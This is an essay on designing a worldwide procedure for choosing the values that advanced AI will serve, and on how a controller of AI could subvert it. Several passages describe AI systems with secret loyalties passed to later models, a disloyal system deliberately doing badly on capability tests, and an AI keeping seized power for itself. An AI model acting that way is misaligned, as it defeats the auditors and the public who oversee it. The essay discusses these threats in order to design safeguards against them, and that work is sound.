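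Readers raised other objections in *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's report. One feared that leaders would use the danger of a coup as an excuse to install allies in AI companies. Another argued that a human seizure of power might be the lesser evil if it ended the race that makes an AI takeover likely. A participant replied that a would-be ruler would have to trust AI systems to seize power with few people watching, and that a disloyal system could then easily keep that power for itself.

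### A design to test

Suppose governments and AI companies agree, while they still need one another, on a procedure for drawing up the list of admissible values. This procedure combines the more promising features of the older institutions.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Petition | A million verified supporters anywhere can put forward a value system |
| Agenda council | 500 adults drawn by lot from the whole world; any three can put forward a value system |
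| Screening | A court with judges from several regions can exclude proposals, but only on published grounds |
| Final vote | Adults worldwide accept or reject the finished list |
| Fallback | If they reject it, nobody may make an irreversible decision, and the procedure starts again |

The council and the petition help different groups. If 1 percent of adults hold a view and everyone drawn agrees to serve, the chance that at least three council members hold it is about 88 percent. For a view held by one adult in a thousand, the chance is about 1.4 percent. But nearly six million adults worldwide would hold that view, and a petition would succeed if about one in six of them signed.

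The fallback denies the controller the advantage that the school superintendent drew from a bad one.

Whoever controls advanced AI would have no formal say over what goes on the agenda, but would run many of the machines that carry messages, check identities and eventually act on the result.

### Ignoring the result

The simplest way to defeat the procedure is to accept the list in public and not carry it out. The Swiss parliament had to act openly when it passed its law without quotas, whereas a controller could depart from the list out of public view, while training a model.

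*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the many decisions that shape an AI system before anyone uses it. Developers choose the data, how to label it, the model's architecture and what the training rewards. A controller could copy the public's list into its AI constitution and then reward something else in training. Bachmann and colleagues want public input at each of these stages. They also recommend that a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, decide how much weight each group's preferences get, so that developers cannot override the public with technical arguments.

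That would make excuses harder, but it would not stop deliberate deception. Forethought warns of secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. A chief executive could order one generation of systems to build the same loyalty into the next, until the systems that run an army or a government had it too.

The best safeguard is to ensure that someone other than the controller can also carry out the decision. Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several providers and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. The same rules could apply to the systems that distribute resources after the vote. Using several providers would fail as a safeguard if they had all built their products with the same compromised AI, so they would also need separate development tools.

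### Manufacturing support

A controller could also get its own proposals onto the list by inventing supporters for them. The student who flooded the net neutrality consultation needed only simple software, but a controller could use advanced AI to give each invented supporter a consistent history and a convincing voice on the phone.

Officials could detect this without visiting every signer. If 30 percent of a petition's signatures were false and officials checked 1,000 randomly chosen signers face to face, their estimate of the false share would usually be within 3 percentage points of the true figure. The best protection is a random check in person by local officials whose organisation does not depend on the controller for its records or staff. A controller might still pay real people to sign, but this would only buy it a place on the list and would not remove anyone else's.

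Whoever controls advanced AI might overwhelm the court with thousands of trivial proposals so that a serious one waits for years. The court could hear proposals in random order, which would at least prevent the controller from choosing which ones wait.

The draw for the council needs protection too. Five independent institutions could each publish a sealed number in advance, open the seals together and use the sum to select the members. Even if only one of the five chose its number at random, the other four could not steer the result, provided that all five opened their seals. They would also have to agree on the register of adults beforehand, since a random draw from a false register would not select members fairly.

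### Persuading the voters

Someone who controls advanced AI but cannot create fake voters may try to persuade real ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI can be. In their first three experiments, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI system or a human persuader.

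The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the subjects, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various human groups.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones. In a fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional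 fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

Most of the effect on opinion later disappeared. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, so a campaign aimed at people who don't want to talk might achieve much less.

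A controller could therefore gain a lot by concentrating its campaign in the last days before a vote. Requiring a second vote about ten months later would remove some of that advantage, but the controller could talk to everyone again before then through chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people already use every week.

Giving both sides equal access to the best model would not solve the problem if the controller supplied it, because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a supplier can tilt the contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. The most promising safeguard is to require a large jury drawn by lot, similar to Bouricius's Policy Juries, to confirm the result. Its members would meet in person for several days without AI assistants and hear each side for the same length of time. This sacrifices some of the legitimacy of a vote by everyone, but organisers can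 control what reaches a jury far more easily than what reaches six billion phones.

### Deciding first

The procedure might take more than two years, with a year for signatures, six months for the court, and ten months between votes. Forethought estimates that one advanced AI system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. The ruling on Stop TTIP came too late for its organisers, and whoever controls advanced AI could make their decision irreversible long before any court ruled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leading company or country could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by seizing untapped sources of power.

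Speeding up the procedure would help a little, but it would give the public less time to think. A standstill would be better. Until the procedure ended, nobody could allocate distant resources or fix the values of the systems that will govern. In the meantime, an interim list would include every value system the court had not excluded, so a controller could not get a shorter list by acting early.

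A standstill needs someone to enforce it. Forethought says protections must be in place before AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup, and this timing is probably the most important condition for this design. Governments would have to agree on the procedure, train the inspectors and divide up command of the machines while the future controller still needed other people's cooperation, because an agreement made afterwards would depend on the controller's goodwill.

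### Can a controller bind itself?

Powerful people have some reason to accept limits early, while none of them knows who will eventually control the strongest AI systems. Each can gain from a rule that restrains whoever does, but anyone who becomes confident of winning no longer has that reason.

Competition can lead a company to drop a promise even earlier. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect that February dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its reason has some merit, since a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But a company could use the same argument to drop a promise to honour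 the public's list, because a rival might impose its own list first.

A joint promise by all the leading companies addresses that worry. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company that broke it would risk little more than its reputation.

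A statute is stronger because a company cannot repeal it alone. California's Adam's Law, for example, can make chatbot companies liable in court even if they change their own policies. Companies still negotiate over the text of such laws, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. A statute offers little protection if the government that writes the laws controls the AI, and one country's legislature does not represent the rest of the world.

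Outside auditors can look for what a controller hides, such as a model's secret loyalty, but to find one they would need to examine the model, its training data and its training code. Forethought doubts that ordinary audits would be enough. The auditors' own AI may be much weaker than the company's, and a disloyal system could deliberately do badly on capability tests. An audit just before a government buys a system may also come too late if an earlier model has already passed its loyalty on to later ones.

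Rival developers could resist a controller even if the law failed. But rivalry pressures each of them to cut corners, and a handful of companies could agree on a list that suited them all and left out everyone else. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup remains serious even with several similarly capable companies, though higher with only one.

These constraints work better together. A statute can give auditors access to a model's training, and a rival's AI can help them understand what they find. It would also help to give several branches of government access to the best AI systems, as Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, suggests in an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi. A court or parliament with its own AI would not have to take the executive's word for what a system was doing.

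A controller might also bind itself by technical means. In Forethought's essay on compromise, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect that superintelligence could make contracts that nobody can break. An AI system could then enforce the public's procedure against its own owner. But a participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that if such a system enforced the wrong values, nobody could reverse the mistake. The system would be safer if it enforced only the standstill and the right to vote, and left the list itself open. Even then, somebody would have to check that it had no secret loyalty and decide what it should do if two courts disagreed about the rules.

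### How long should the list be?

MacAskill and Moorhouse are hopeful about bargains between people with different values. For example, people who care mostly about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom could use the same resources to create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. A minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those minds well, if doing so required little of the majority. A controller who gave influence to only a few values would rule out many of these bargains and be less likely to include the people whose moral views are right.

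Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* adds an argument based on the number of people involved. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each values filling her own galaxy with copies of herself at 1,000, and any galaxy full of happy, flourishing people at 1, whoever created it. Acting alone, each owner chooses the copies and gets 1,000. If all agree to create flourishing people instead, each gets 1,000,000.

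With only 100 owners, the same agreement would give each of them 100, so they would all keep to their copies. Owners would gain by cooperating only if there were more than 1,000 of them. On these assumptions, a controller who shared the future among a few friends could lose nearly everything the group valued in common.

The agreement is fragile because an owner who breaks it while the others keep it gets 1,000 from her own galaxy and 999,999 from theirs, 999 more than if she had contributed. Forethought therefore combines widely shared power with a government that can tax people for goals they vote for. The result also depends on people valuing each additional galaxy as much as the last, and nobody can know whether they will. People might also agree on a bad goal, and Forethought mentions sadism as one that many could conceivably share.

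The strongest argument for a shorter list of participants is that each additional participant could extort the others as well as bargain with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with the right moral view would be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

People's values are a poor guide to whether they will make threats. Extortion benefits anyone who wants more resources, whether they would use them for art, worship or copies of themselves. A court that excluded unpopular values would leave out many harmless people and still admit extortionists with respectable values. It should instead forbid conduct, such as making threats or creating beings to torment them, and admit whatever remains of a value system once its supporters give up that conduct. This would completely exclude the few value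 systems that aim only at cruelty.

### Excluding a value for a limited time

In this design, only the court can exclude a value. The controller cannot safely make that decision, and the minaret ban showed that a popular majority cannot either. The court should need a two-thirds majority to exclude a value, and it should have to publish its reasons. Whoever wants the exclusion should have to prove that the value requires forbidden conduct.

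Supporters of an excluded value should get a chance to amend their proposal, a chance the European Commission did not give the organisers of the Save Europe Act. If that failed, they could appeal to judges who had taken no part in the first decision. A panel drawn by lot could then decide whether the published grounds for exclusion needed changing, since judges who apply a rule every day may stop questioning it.

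If the court wrongly admits a plan to torment people, they may suffer before anyone can stop it, whereas wrongly excluding a harmless value delays its supporters. The court should therefore be able to suspend dangerous conduct quickly on preliminary evidence, but every exclusion should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 25 years, unless the court finds new reasons to renew it.

An expiry date is useless if the others have already divided everything in a single decision, so part of the future's resources would have to stay unallocated, reserved for values that the court excluded by mistake or that nobody had thought of.

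MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people with some moral views need only a tiny share of cosmic resources to achieve nearly everything they want, so a reserve of 1 percent could satisfy many latecomers. It would do much less for people who value each additional galaxy as much as the last. The reserve would also tempt every later government, so command over its guardians would have to be divided in the same way as command over the systems that carry out the list.

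### Those who cannot sign or be drawn

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much past progress, such as the spread of civil rights, happened because people who suffered injustice organised and protested. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, but chickens cannot organise or protest, and neither can people who do not yet exist. Digital minds might be able to speak, but their makers could design them never to complain and even to enjoy their servitude.

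A wider list gives these beings some indirect protection, because people who care about them can bargain on their behalf. That protection depends on how many such people there are and how much they have to offer. A more reliable arrangement would give guardians their own right to propose values, challenge an exclusion and ask the court for a standstill.

Some countries have appointed guardians for future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot overrule their decisions. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001 and let it lapse after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Guardians are therefore easy to remove when their office depends on the people they are meant to restrain. In this design, the court could appoint them for long terms and pay them from the reserve.

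Guardians would also have to work out what their wards want. For animals, they could rely on evidence about pain and fear. Future people's wants are harder to judge, because their values may differ from ours in ways nobody can predict. The safest course for their guardians is to defend the reserve and the right to reopen the list, without choosing values for them.

If AI systems have interests of their own, it would be unjust to ignore them. But if each copy could sign petitions and vote, a controller could run a billion copies of a loyal system and outvote the entire population of most countries. The systems' own testimony would not settle whether they have interests, since the company that trains a system can influence what it says it wants.

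For now, it would be better to give AI systems a fixed number of guardians than a vote for each copy. The guardians should be independent of the developers and have access to the training records, so they can judge whether a system's stated wishes are more than a product of its training. A fixed number might give too little weight to a very large population of digital minds. If better evidence showed that these minds could suffer, the reserve would leave something to share with them.
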